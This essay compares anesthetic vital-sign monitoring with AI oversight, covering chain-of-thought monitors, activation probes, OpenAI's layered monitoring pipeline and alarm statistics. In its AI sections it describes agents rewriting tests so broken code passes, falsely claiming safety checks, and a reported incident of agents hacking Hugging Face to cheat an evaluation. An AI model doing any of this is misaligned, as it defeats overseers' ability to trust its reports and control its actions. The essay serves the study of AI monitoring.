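# Vital signs in anesthesia and the search for comparable real-time warning signals in AI

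## The anesthetist's readings and the AI signals compared with them

Anesthetic monitoring means measuring a patient's oxygen supply, breathing and circulation throughout an operation, so that a trained person can step in before an abnormality becomes an injury. Much of this monitoring relies on three readings: oxygen saturation, end-tidal carbon dioxide and blood pressure. People who oversee AI systems would like similar readings, and they have put much of their effort into two candidates. One is the reasoning text that many language models write before they answer, and the other is a small detector that takes its input from the numbers inside a model as it runs. How far either candidate deserves the trust that anesthetists place in their readings depends on the reasons for that trust, and a single emergency, the misplaced breathing tube, illustrates most of them.

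### A tube in the wrong passage

Before many operations, an anesthetist gives drugs that stop the patient's breathing, then passes a tube through the mouth into the trachea (the windpipe) so that a machine can ventilate the lungs. The esophagus opens just behind the trachea. If the tube slips into the esophagus, oxygen goes to the stomach instead of the lungs.

Breathing tubes enter the esophagus more often than many clinicians think. *Preventing unrecognised oesophageal intubation* (Chrimes, Higgs and colleagues, 2022), a guideline from several international airway societies, cites a study that found this in 1 of 18 emergency intubations of critically ill patients, and a lower rate in planned surgery. Someone usually notices, but a British national audit recorded nine cases in which nobody noticed in time; six of those patients died and one had brain damage. From the audit's figures, Chrimes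 and colleagues estimate that severe harm occurs in roughly one in a million intubations for anesthesia and one in 10,000 in emergency departments, though they warn that both numbers are very uncertain.

Carbon dioxide is the first reading to change. The body produces the gas all the time, the blood carries it to the lungs, and each breath out removes some. The stomach normally holds almost none, so a tube in the esophagus typically gives a flat trace, though it sometimes gives a few shrinking bumps. *Capnography for detection of accidental oesophageal intubation* (1983) reports on 20 patients who each had one tube in the trachea and another in the esophagus at the same time. In nine of them, earlier ventilation by face mask had pushed some exhaled gas into the stomach. Fizzy drinks can also leave carbon dioxide there. Chrimes and colleagues therefore require the trace to rise as the patient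 breathes out and fall as the patient breathes in, stay the same height or grow over at least seven breaths (35 seconds at 12 breaths a minute), peak more than 1 kilopascal (7.5 mmHg) above its baseline, and make sense for that patient.

Saturation falls later, because patients usually breathe extra oxygen beforehand and their lungs hold a reserve. With the fullest possible reserve, according to *Preintubation Machine-Delivered Pressure Support Ventilation With Positive End-Expiratory Pressure*, a healthy adult who stops breathing takes up to nine minutes to drop below 80 percent, while a child or an obese adult takes three minutes or less. *Personalizing Peri-Intubation Oxygenation in Patients at Risk of Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* (2026) gives average times to reach 90 percent of 382 seconds in adolescents, 160 in children and 97 in newborns. These times are how long the anesthetist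 has to act. Because of this delay, a good saturation just after intubation is poor evidence that the tube is correctly placed, which is why Chrimes and colleagues want teams to disregard it whenever the carbon dioxide is missing.

The remedy is to take the tube out, ventilate the patient through a face mask or a device that sits above the larynx, and try again. The guideline makes this the default even when the anesthetist feels sure of the tube's position, because leaving a misplaced tube in can kill within minutes, while removing a correctly placed one usually does little harm. Teams should therefore accept that they will remove some correctly placed tubes. If removal looks dangerous, they should look again with a laryngoscope (the instrument that exposes the larynx) and add a second check such as ultrasound or a flexible camera.

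Some are uncomfortable with how much weight this puts on one reading. El-Boghdadly and Pandit (2025), in *In Response*, defend having cited a report of a patient who died after a team removed a correctly placed tube because there was no carbon dioxide trace. They concede that the report lacks detail, and the guideline's supporters have criticized its use. A misplaced tube may also produce a trace. *Combining Anatomical, Clinical, and Physiological Signs in Confirming Correct Tracheal Tube Placement* (2025) discusses one case in which the tube's tip seems to have lain in or at the top of the esophagus. That trace covered only three breaths, well short of the seven the guideline requires, so the case does not refute the guideline's criteria, but it does show why a casual glance at the trace is not enough.

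Staff must also interpret a flat trace correctly and act on it. In the fatal cases that Chrimes and colleagues collected from coroners and news reports, teams often had the evidence but explained it away as cardiac arrest or a severe spasm of the airways. Experienced doctors may be especially prone to this mistake, since most of the missing traces they have seen had a cause other than a misplaced tube. A rule for the team therefore requires the person placing the tube and the assistant to each check the readings and say aloud what they see.

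### How the sensors work

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger or an ear and shines red and infrared light through it. Hemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than hemoglobin without it. Skin, bone and venous blood absorb light as well, but fairly steadily, while arterial blood arrives in pulses. The device therefore separates the pulsing part of each light signal (AC) from the steady part (DC) and computes a ratio:

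R = (AC_red / DC_red) ÷ (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

A calibration curve converts R to a saturation. Healthy people have readings of about 96 to 100 percent. Doctors generally regard anything under 90 percent as low, and 90 is a common alarm setting.

The capnograph also uses infrared light, at a wavelength that carbon dioxide absorbs strongly. The more carbon dioxide in the breath, the less light reaches the detector. The screen plots the carbon dioxide level through each breath. The level at the end of the breath out is the end-tidal reading, normally around 35 to 45 mmHg, and clinicians usually set the alarms somewhat outside that range. The 1 kilopascal limit in the intubation guideline is far lower because it is meant only to tell a ventilated patient from an unventilated one. A low reading can also come from a failing heart, since blood has to bring the gas to the lungs, so the anesthetist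 needs other readings to tell a ventilation problem from a circulation problem.

Anesthetists usually measure blood pressure with a cuff. It squeezes the arm until blood stops flowing, then slowly deflates while a sensor detects the small pressure swings that each heartbeat makes in the cuff. The swings are largest near the mean arterial pressure, and an algorithm estimates the upper and lower pressures from their pattern. In riskier operations, a thin tube inside an artery gives a continuous reading. Many anesthetists treat a mean below about 65 mmHg as a reason to act, though the basis for this limit is disputed. They monitor pressure to judge whether blood is reaching the brain, heart and kidneys, but it is only an indirect guide. If the breathing tube is misplaced, blood pressure may look normal until lack of oxygen starts to affect the heart.

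The American Society of Anesthesiologists includes all three readings in its minimum standard. According to OpenAnesthesia's summary, *ASA Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring*, every anesthetic requires a pulse oximeter with an audible tone and an alarm, and a blood pressure measurement at least every five minutes. General anesthesia also requires continual end-tidal carbon dioxide monitoring. A qualified professional must stay in the room throughout.

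### Three questions for any measurement

Medicine has terms for judging whether a reading can be relied on. Many of these terms come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration and National Institutes of Health. It covers biomarkers, which are measurable characteristics that indicate a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment.

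A reading is analytically valid if it correctly measures the quantity it is named for. A technician can test a capnograph by feeding in gas with a known share of carbon dioxide and comparing the reading with that share. The working group states explicitly that passing such a test establishes technical performance but not whether the reading is useful.

Clinical validity is the degree to which that quantity identifies or predicts the condition that matters, such as whether an absent trace means that the lungs are getting no air. In the esophageal case, someone can establish the ground truth independently by looking down the patient's throat again.

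A reading has utility if acting on it leaves people better off. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines utility more broadly, as either a net improvement in health or useful information about a disease and its management. For an alarm, a net improvement in health is the harder and more relevant test. An accurate, predictive reading can still fail it if nobody has a remedy, if the warning comes too late, or if false alarms provoke harmful responses.

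All of this holds only within what the glossary calls a context of use, a statement of how and why someone will use the tool. A pulse oximeter, for example, can track a patient's oxygen through a long operation, but it is a bad instrument for checking whether a breathing tube placed a minute ago is in the windpipe.

Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, added a further stage for wearables and similar digital products, in which software turns a raw sensor signal into a health measure. This stage, verification, comes first and tests the sensor alone on the bench, for example by strapping an accelerometer to a shaking table whose motion the engineers already know. Analytical validation then tests the algorithm that turns the signal into, say, a step count, and clinical validation tests the result in people with and without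 the condition. Utility remains a separate question after all three. They also insist that evaluators set their pass marks before the bench tests begin, so that no one can choose a flattering cut-off afterwards.

*Validation framework for in vivo digital measures* (2025) applies the idea to animal research and treats the algorithm as a new kind of assay, subject to the usual rules of analytical validation. This is the closest link between medicine and AI. Verification is comparatively easy in AI because software can copy a model's text and internal numbers exactly. It is harder to show that a score computed from those numbers measures deception, because there is no reference standard containing a known amount of deception to test the score against.

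### What a monitor can read in an AI system

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It answers a request one small piece at a time. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and feeding the results back in, so that it can work through a long task with little human involvement.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. Developers therefore add monitors. A monitor can be a person or an ordinary program, but according to the report it is now common to use a second language model, which receives the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Ideally, the monitor blocks a harmful action before it takes effect.

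The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. In its chain of thought, the agent might consider several repairs, find them all difficult, and then propose changing the test so that the broken program passes. A monitor that reads this text can flag the plan before the agent changes the test. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such monitoring offers a rare chance to catch an intent to misbehave, though they acknowledge that it will miss some misbehavior.

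Activations are the other raw material. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and these lists carry whatever the model uses to arrive at its next word. They come without labels. To build a probe, researchers collect examples in which some property is present, for instance deceptive replies, and examples in which it is absent. They record the activations h at a chosen layer for every example, then fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that the score

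s = w · h + b

comes out high for the first group and low for the second. Afterwards the probe can score new text at very little cost, because the model has computed h already. An alarm sounds when s passes a threshold.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses both materials together. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), probes do the first screening in the company's monitoring system, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and another agent investigates whatever the reviewer flags. OpenAI also sends on a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes cleared, to check what they miss. Some of the most sensitive activity, including the training runs of its most advanced models, goes straight to the reviewer.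 This activity is reviewed at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work, and the company is moving toward reviewing it at least every 30 minutes. A capnograph, by comparison, updates with every breath. Whether 30 minutes is fast or slow depends on how quickly an agent can do damage, and the field has no established equivalent of anesthesia's tables of desaturation times.

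All these arrangements depend on monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability depends on the quality of the monitor as well as the evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that scores rose when a weak monitor did more computation on the same strong agent. A chain of thought is therefore more like a medical specimen than a reading, since the result depends on which monitor analyzes it.

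### What "healthy" could mean for a model

An anesthetist can name the injury to prevent. The equivalent for an AI system is less obvious, and there are at least three candidates: a model can make errors, exceed its instructions, or deceive the people who oversee it. UK AISI similarly distinguishes between mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies.

These conditions leave different traces. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because it misread a file name, its chain of thought may look orderly, since the only flaw is a false premise, and a probe for deception has nothing to detect. An agent that breaks into a computer it has no permission to use leaves evidence in its tool log, whatever led it to do so. If an agent claims to have run a safety check that it never ran, every action in the log may be harmless, and the problem is that the log doesn't match the claim.

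A real incident can involve more than one kind of failure. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were gathering information on how to cheat on an evaluation. The break-in exceeded their authority, and the cheating was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, built probes specifically to detect reward hacking. Such a probe may detect reward hacking very well and still be useless for detecting honest errors, just as an accurate oximeter can miss a misplaced breathing tube for minutes.

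A second difficulty mostly does not arise in anesthesia. Lack of oxygen harms any patient, but the same commands from an AI agent can be a crime or legitimate work, depending on who asked for them. A security team, for example, may want an agent to break into the team's own test server. A monitor cannot distinguish these cases using the commands alone, so the ground truth has to include what the agent had permission to do. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found reliable ground-truth data frequently unavailable at scale for AI systems in live use.

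### Counting alarms

Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 agent tasks, 100 of which are dangerous, and investigators later learn which ones. The numbers are invented.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases in which the alarm sounds, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it sounds, 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent. Specificity is the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent, 95 percent. Even at these rates, only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14 percent, point to real danger. For any test, in medicine or AI, this share falls as the condition becomes rarer. If just 10 tasks in 10,000 were dangerous, fewer than 2 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

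*Comparison of end-tidal carbon dioxide, oxygen saturation and clinical signs* reports an experiment on rats. As a test for a tube in the esophagus, oxygen saturation had a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9, so it missed half the misplaced tubes and gave a false alarm for a tenth of the correctly placed ones. In 43 percent of the rats, saturation never fell below 85 percent. End-tidal carbon dioxide was the most reliable early sign. The results may not hold for people, but the ranking is what one would expect from the oxygen reserve.

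The threshold is the value at which the alarm sounds. Lowering it on a danger score catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed danger or a false alarm would do, which is the argument both for removing a breathing tube when its placement is in doubt and for OpenAI's oversensitive first screen.

Researchers often want one number instead of two. *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies sensitivity by specificity, which gives the monitor in the table a score of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A coin toss gets 0.25, and a monitor that flags every case gets 0. A more common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

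An AUROC describes no particular threshold, so two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many dangerous cases they catch at a given false-alarm rate. For example, a monitor that scores 80 percent of dangerous cases above every harmless one, but cannot tell the other 20 percent from harmless cases, has an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A second monitor that scores 80 percent of harmless cases below every dangerous one, but cannot tell the other 20 percent from dangerous cases, also has an AUROC of 0.9. If the people on duty can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the first monitor catches about 80 percent of the dangerous cases and the second catches 5 percent.

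## How oxygen saturation and exhaled carbon dioxide became trusted

### Calibrating an oximeter on volunteers

A pulse oximeter converts a ratio of red to infrared light into an estimate of oxygen saturation. Its maker has to find the calibration curve for this conversion by experiment, because fingers scatter light in such complicated ways that optics alone cannot predict it. Healthy volunteers wear the device and breathe gas with less and less oxygen. At each step, a technician draws arterial blood and measures the share of hemoglobin carrying oxygen with a laboratory instrument called a CO-oximeter. This value, written SaO2, is the ground truth, and the maker fits the curve so that the device's estimate, SpO2, agrees with it.

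Manufacturers then test the finished device. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, recommends testing it on at least 150 healthy adults who did not help produce the curve. They should supply at least 3,000 pairs of simultaneous oximeter and blood values, with at least 30 percent of the pairs in each of three bands: 70 to 80 percent saturation, 80 to 90, and 90 to 100. Manufacturers should account for every pair, including those in which the device gave no valid reading, so that a device cannot pass because its failures were left out.

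The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error:

A_rms = √(average of (SpO2 − SaO2)²)

The FDA recommends an A_rms below 3 percentage points, with enough data to rule out a true value of 3 or more. Even at an A_rms of 3, about a third of a device's readings are off by more than 3 points if its errors are bell-shaped and centered on zero. In its sample warning label, the agency says that a displayed 90 percent may correspond to a true saturation of 87 to 93, and a displayed 80 to one of 75 to 85, and that a fall from 97 to 90 may mean more than any single number.

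Testers do not lower healthy people's oxygen saturation below 70 percent, so there are no reference measurements below that level, and the sample label carries a warning that manufacturers typically have not verified accuracy there. This hardly matters for an alarm, because a patient at 70 percent needs help at once, and the anesthetist would respond the same way whether the true figure was 65 or 55.

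Cold fingers, poor circulation, movement and nail polish can make an oximeter's reading unreliable. The FDA therefore wants oximeters to display a warning when the light signal is too poor to trust. If a device takes more than 30 seconds to update, the FDA also wants it to warn when the number on the screen is out of date.

### Errors in darker skin

A calibration curve is less reliable when the volunteers differ from the patients. Some oximeters read too high in people with dark skin, especially when their oxygen is low. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarizes a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, who date the first reports of this error to nearly 40 years ago, about when oximeters were entering operating rooms.

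In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. A team led by Johns Hopkins University researchers searched the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. According to Sleep Review, 25 percent of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin color, up from 4.1 percent before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have run the tests and left them out of the summary, so the share of devices tested this way could be higher.

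Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured the error of five fingertip oximeters by comparing their readings with 5,656 arterial blood samples from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of relying on ethnicity. On average the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

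A difference of a point or so had a large effect on the number of missed cases. Martin and colleagues counted how often the oximeter showed more than 94 percent when the blood value was 92 percent or lower. Depending on the device, this happened in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of readings in light-skinned patients and 7.6 to 62.2 percent in dark-skinned patients. Almost nine in ten of the low blood values lay between 88 and 92 percent, so a small shift could move many readings across the threshold. False alarms became rarer as skin got darker. In effect, the same alarm setting went off at a lower blood oxygen level in patients with darker skin.

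The study covers cheap devices that England's National Health Service lent to people at home during the covid-19 pandemic. The patients also wore hospital monitors, but Martin and colleagues did not evaluate those, so the figures may not apply to the operating room. In HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026), Thomas Valley, who co-wrote an editorial on the study, warns that an ambulance crew might leave a patient at home because of a falsely normal reading. Under anesthesia, such a reading could delay an alarm.

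The FDA issued a safety warning in 2021, consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024, and proposed limits in its 2025 draft. Manufacturers would sort their volunteers into three groups using a ten-step color chart, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each group. The average error would have to differ by less than 3.5 points between any two groups at saturations from 70 to 85 percent, and by less than 1.5 points above that. Some existing oximeters may already meet these limits, and the FDA has offered to review their new labels within 30 days. But the limits apply to average error, and the English results show how many cases can be missed with an average difference of about that size. A limit on the miss rate at a stated alarm setting would address the danger more directly.

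In April 2026 the FDA's page for the draft still carried the words "Not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing the guidance is on the agency's second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year. ISO has moved faster. The third edition of its oximeter standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), lowers the maximum permitted error, calls for more volunteers with more varied skin tones, and requires manufacturers to determine how much the error varies with pigmentation. Better sensors seem possible. Philips (2026), which makes patient monitors, reports an A_rms of 1.6 percent for a new clip sensor, and a difference of less than 0.5 percent between light and dark skin at saturations of 85 percent and above.

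### How the readings became compulsory

Anesthesiologists in the United States made these readings compulsory long before anyone had settled such questions, and lawsuits were a large part of the reason. Eichhorn (2024), in *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology*, recalls that anesthesiologists accounted for 3 percent of Harvard's medical faculty but 12 percent of its malpractice payouts. In 1982, viewers of a national television documentary had heard that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage under anesthesia. Harvard's insurer asked the heads of anesthesia at its nine teaching hospitals to deal with the problem, and they formed a committee chaired by Eichhorn, an anesthesiologist. The committee reviewed every anesthesia claim from 1976 to 1984 and concluded that most of the catastrophes involved an unnoticed failure of ventilation.

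Harvard's minimum rules for monitoring patients during anesthesia took effect on July 1, 1985. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) presents them as the first of their kind and says one hope was that they would slow the rise in malpractice costs. The committee called them standards rather than guidelines so that a doctor who ignored them would have little defense in court. They required continuous monitoring of breathing and circulation, but mentioned capnography and pulse oximetry only as possible methods.

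The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) used the Harvard rules as a template and adopted its own monitoring standards in October 1986. According to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020), the ASA insisted that a qualified person stay in the room because some anesthetists still left patients alone on a ventilator while they took a break. It only "encouraged" oximetry at first because many hospitals did not yet own the instruments, then required it at the first revision in 1989. Capnography went from encouraged to required some years later.

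Eichhorn says the standards were mainly meant to change behavior. Before them, an anesthetist might look around every five minutes, write down the vital signs and go back to a crossword. The standards required constant attention, and the instruments were a means to that end. The effect of the instruments is hard to isolate because hospitals were changing their staff's habits and their equipment at the same time.

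### Accidents before and after the Harvard standards

To check whether accidents had become rarer, Eichhorn then reviewed about 1,001,000 anesthetics given to relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, Islam and Auerbach's evidence review for the US government, reports that he found 11 major accidents (deaths, brain damage or cardiac arrests) caused solely by anesthesia. He judged eight of them preventable, because the patient had not received enough ventilation or oxygen. Only one of the 11 happened after the standards took effect.

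That leaves ten accidents in roughly 682,000 cases before the change and one in 319,000 after it, so the rate fell to about a fifth of what it had been. (Some accounts put 11 accidents in the earlier period, which makes the fall slightly larger.) Yet the difference was not statistically significant. The later period contained 32 percent of the cases, so if the standards had no effect, it should have had about 3.5 of the 11 accidents across both periods. Chance alone would still have given it one or none about 9 percent of the time, and researchers conventionally want that figure below 5 percent.

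In *Pulse oximetry and capnography in anaesthetic practice* (1991), Duncan and Cohen estimated that the Harvard figures were unlikely to reach statistical significance before 2030. They found the same difficulty in the record of another hospital, where doctors had counted 11 cardiac arrests from lack of oxygen in 163,240 anesthetics, then none in 31,000 after oximetry became routine. At the old rate, the later group would have had about two arrests on average, and it would have had none by chance roughly one time in eight.

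Even a significant fall would not have shown what caused it. Duncan and Cohen point out that training became longer and new drugs and written rules arrived in the same years. Anesthetic deaths also fell in Britain and Canada, independently of the new monitors. Eichhorn dates Harvard's last accident that monitoring could have prevented to August 1985, one month after the standards began and well before they made either instrument compulsory. The improvement there may therefore owe as much to constant attention as to the instruments.

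Eichhorn relies more on insurance premiums, which fell by 66 percent for Harvard's anesthesiologists from 1986 to 1991. He argues that insurers would have cut premiums only if accidents had become fewer and milder. The drop is reasonable evidence that anesthesia became safer, but like the accident counts, it doesn't show why, because insurers can charge less without knowing what caused claims to fall.

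### What malpractice claims can show

Rare accidents are easier to study by starting from cases that have already happened. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anesthesiologists read 1,175 closed malpractice claims from 17 insurance companies, filed between 1974 and 1988. They had enough information in 1,097 claims to judge whether additional monitors, including ones not yet available at the time, would have prevented the injury. According to Duncan and Cohen, problems with oxygenation or ventilation accounted for most of the severe injuries, and the reviewers thought more than a third could have been averted. They believed oximetry and capnography together would have prevented 93 percent of the avoidable cases.

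These are opinions formed in hindsight. A reviewer who already knows that a patient suffocated can easily imagine an alarm sounding in time and somebody acting on it. The claims also omit operations in which a monitor gave a false alarm or a careful anesthetist noticed the trouble unaided, so they can't be used to calculate a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate. Duncan and Cohen note that greater vigilance might have prevented the same injuries. They also mention an analysis of 100 later claims in which patients were harmed even though an oximeter was in use, sometimes because nobody responded to it or because staff stopped monitoring too early.

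In the claims, severe injuries clustered around the two failures that these instruments detect, and both failures usually have a simple remedy. That is a good reason to expect a benefit from the instruments, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

### The Danish trial

Five anesthesia departments in Denmark tested oximetry by randomly assigning 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without an oximeter in the operating room and the recovery room.

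| | With oximeter | Without oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) | 19 times as frequent | |
| Myocardial ischemia during surgery | 12 patients | 26 patients |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Median hospital stay | 5 days | 5 days |
| Deaths in hospital | equal number | equal number |

The 19-fold difference in the first row is in how often staff detected low oxygen, not how often patients had it. Staff without an oximeter had to rely on cruder signs, such as the color of the patient's skin, and missed nearly all the episodes that an oximeter would have revealed. The figure is therefore strong evidence that oximeters improve detection, but it provides no evidence about harm to patients.

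Staff also acted on the readings. In the recovery room, patients with oximeters received oxygen at higher flow rates and were more likely to leave with extra oxygen and to get naloxone, a drug that reverses the effect of opioids on breathing. Monitoring changed care more often in sicker patients.

The investigators recognized myocardial ischemia, a shortage of oxygen in the heart muscle, by chest pain or a change in the electrocardiogram. Neither requires an oximeter, so this comparison is fairer than the one for hypoxemia. Ischemia occurred in 12 patients monitored with oximetry and 26 without, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 3 percent of the time if oximetry had no effect. This is the trial's best evidence that oximetry protected anyone, but it rests on 38 patients, and the investigators compared many outcomes, which made it likelier that one would look significant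 by luck. Other cardiovascular events were about equally common in both groups.

Complications were slightly more common with oximeters, though the difference was well within the range of chance. Assuming the two percentages are exact and the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 percentage points fewer complications to 1.4 points more. A substantial drop in the overall complication rate is therefore very unlikely. But the trial could easily have missed a drop in the few complications caused by undetected lack of oxygen, because it would have been hard to detect among infections and other problems that no oximeter can prevent.

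The anesthesiologists' opinions of oximeters were more favorable than the statistical results. In questionnaires, 18 percent reported a situation in which an oximeter had helped to avoid a serious event, and 80 percent felt more secure with one.

### The Cochrane review

For *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, a systematic review published by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) gathered every randomized trial they could find. The five trials included 22,992 patients, nine-tenths of them from the Danish trial, and differed too much for their results to be combined.

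Two small trials, with 235 patients in total, fill a gap that the Danish trial left. Every patient wore an oximeter, but staff could not see the control group's readings, except for prolonged drops in one trial. An episode of low saturation was therefore equally likely to be recorded in either group. Hypoxemia was significantly less common among patients whose readings were visible. Seeing the readings evidently led staff to prevent or correct low oxygen as well as to notice it.

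The reviewers found no corresponding improvement in patients' outcomes. Patients monitored with oximetry had no better memory or other mental function after surgery, and no fewer complications or deaths. A trial of 1,219 patients recovering from heart and chest surgery showed no overall reduction in transfers to intensive care. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they had found no evidence that oximetry affects the outcome of anesthesia, and called its value for improving outcomes questionable. They added that all the trials took place in countries with high standards of care, and that oximetry may matter more where staff and equipment are scarce.

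### How large a trial would have to be

The equal number of deaths in the Danish trial is much less informative than it seems. Duncan and Cohen cite two estimates of the death rate from anesthesia: about 1 in 10,000 in older studies and 1 in 185,000 in a British study from the 1980s. They caution that the studies defined such deaths differently. Even at the higher rate, a control group of about 10,400 patients would have one anesthetic death on average. Most deaths in hospital after surgery have other causes.

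A standard formula gives the number of patients a trial would need. If p₁ is the death rate without the monitor and p₂ the rate with it, and both are small, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5 percent level. Suppose oximetry halves a death rate of 1 in 10,000. Then p₁ is 0.0001, p₂ is 0.00005, and n comes to about 471,000 in each group. The table gives approximate totals for both groups together.

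| Anesthetic death rate without the monitor | Monitor prevents half the deaths | Monitor prevents all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 940,000 patients | 157,000 patients |
| 1 in 185,000 | 17 million patients | 2.9 million patients |

The Danish trial was about 45 times too small to detect a halving of anesthetic deaths at the higher death rate, and more than seven times too small to detect their complete elimination. Its results for anesthetic deaths would probably have looked the same whether oximetry prevented all of them or none.

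### Was the trust justified?

Eichhorn, who defends the monitoring standards, writes that doctors recognized in the late 1980s that nobody would ever run a randomized trial of safety monitoring as a whole, partly because it would need enormous numbers of patients and partly because a control group without monitoring would be unethical. The argument about numbers holds up well, but the ethical argument is weaker for oximetry alone, since the Danish departments withheld it from about half of the patients in their trial when the ASA already required it.

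Defenders of these monitors also argue from physiology. A patient whose lungs receive no oxygen will die, but an anesthetist who learns of the problem can usually correct it, and the injury may come several minutes after the first abnormal reading. The case for capnography depends almost entirely on this argument, because none of the trials in the Cochrane review tested capnography. The argument is strongest when a breathing tube is misplaced.

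Occasional readings by staff can also miss most long episodes of low oxygen saturation. Sun, Sessler and colleagues (2015), in *Postoperative Hypoxemia Is Common and Persistent*, recorded saturation continuously in 833 patients on hospital wards after surgery, without showing the results to the staff. Nurses took readings every four to six hours. More than a third of the patients had an episode of at least an hour below 90 percent, and the nurses' records missed 90 percent of these episodes. One patient spent 2,026 minutes below 90 percent, but the lowest reading in the nurses' notes for that patient was 92 percent. Waking a patient to take the reading probably raised it. The researchers studied wards, not operating rooms, and did not test whether the low readings led to harm.

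Critics reply that a plausible rationale and good detection do not show that monitoring benefits patients. Duncan and Cohen applied the criteria epidemiologists use to decide whether an association is causal, including its strength, consistency and timing. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that the monitors reduced deaths or injuries. They also estimated how many patients hospitals would have to monitor to prevent one serious event, on the generous assumption that monitoring prevents every arrest it could. The estimates ranged from 8,000 to 77,519 patients, depending on the study. By comparison, doctors had to screen 1,592 women in their fifties by mammography to prevent one death. Money spent on monitors might have saved more lives elsewhere. New equipment can also do harm, for example if staff watch the screen instead of the patient or grow used to ignoring alarms.

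Islam and Auerbach similarly write that the ASA introduced its standards with "only speculative evidence of their benefit", and that doctors accepted them largely because they seemed obviously sensible. Islam and Auerbach suspect that the benefit may be too small for any feasible study to detect. A benefit that small could still be important. At one accident avoided per 77,519 patients, the least favorable of Duncan and Cohen's figures, about 13 people in every million anesthetized would be spared death or serious injury.

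The critics are right about the history. The ASA made oximetry compulsory before anyone had published a large trial, and the trial that followed did not show fewer complications or deaths. But the defenders have the better case on whether anesthetists should rely on the readings today. Oximetry clearly detects episodes of low oxygen that people miss, and two small trials suggest that it also reduces them. Evidence on deaths is missing, but no trial of realistic size could have provided it. Duncan and Cohen themselves thought it would be foolish to ignore monitoring for lack of proof, and compared the monitors to a car's speedometer, which nobody expects a trial to justify.

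Anesthetists could adopt these monitors without outcome trials because they could check the readings against blood samples, knew how the injury came about, and had a remedy that worked within minutes and did little harm if the alarm was false. This history is a much weaker precedent for adopting another alarm without such trials if any of these conditions is missing. Even with all of them in place, the oximeter's bias against patients with dark skin persisted for decades after it was first reported.

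Islam and Auerbach expect that future studies will have to give every patient the standard monitors, so researchers are unlikely to repeat the experiment and can only compare additions to those monitors. New instruments also face a stricter test. According to Eichhorn, the ASA now searches the literature exhaustively and has statisticians review it before recommending a practice. He gives the example of a monitor of the brain under anesthesia, which would have to pass this test. He doubts that the ASA will ever again issue detailed standards like those of 1986.

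## Blood pressure and anesthetic depth: medical readings with disputed thresholds

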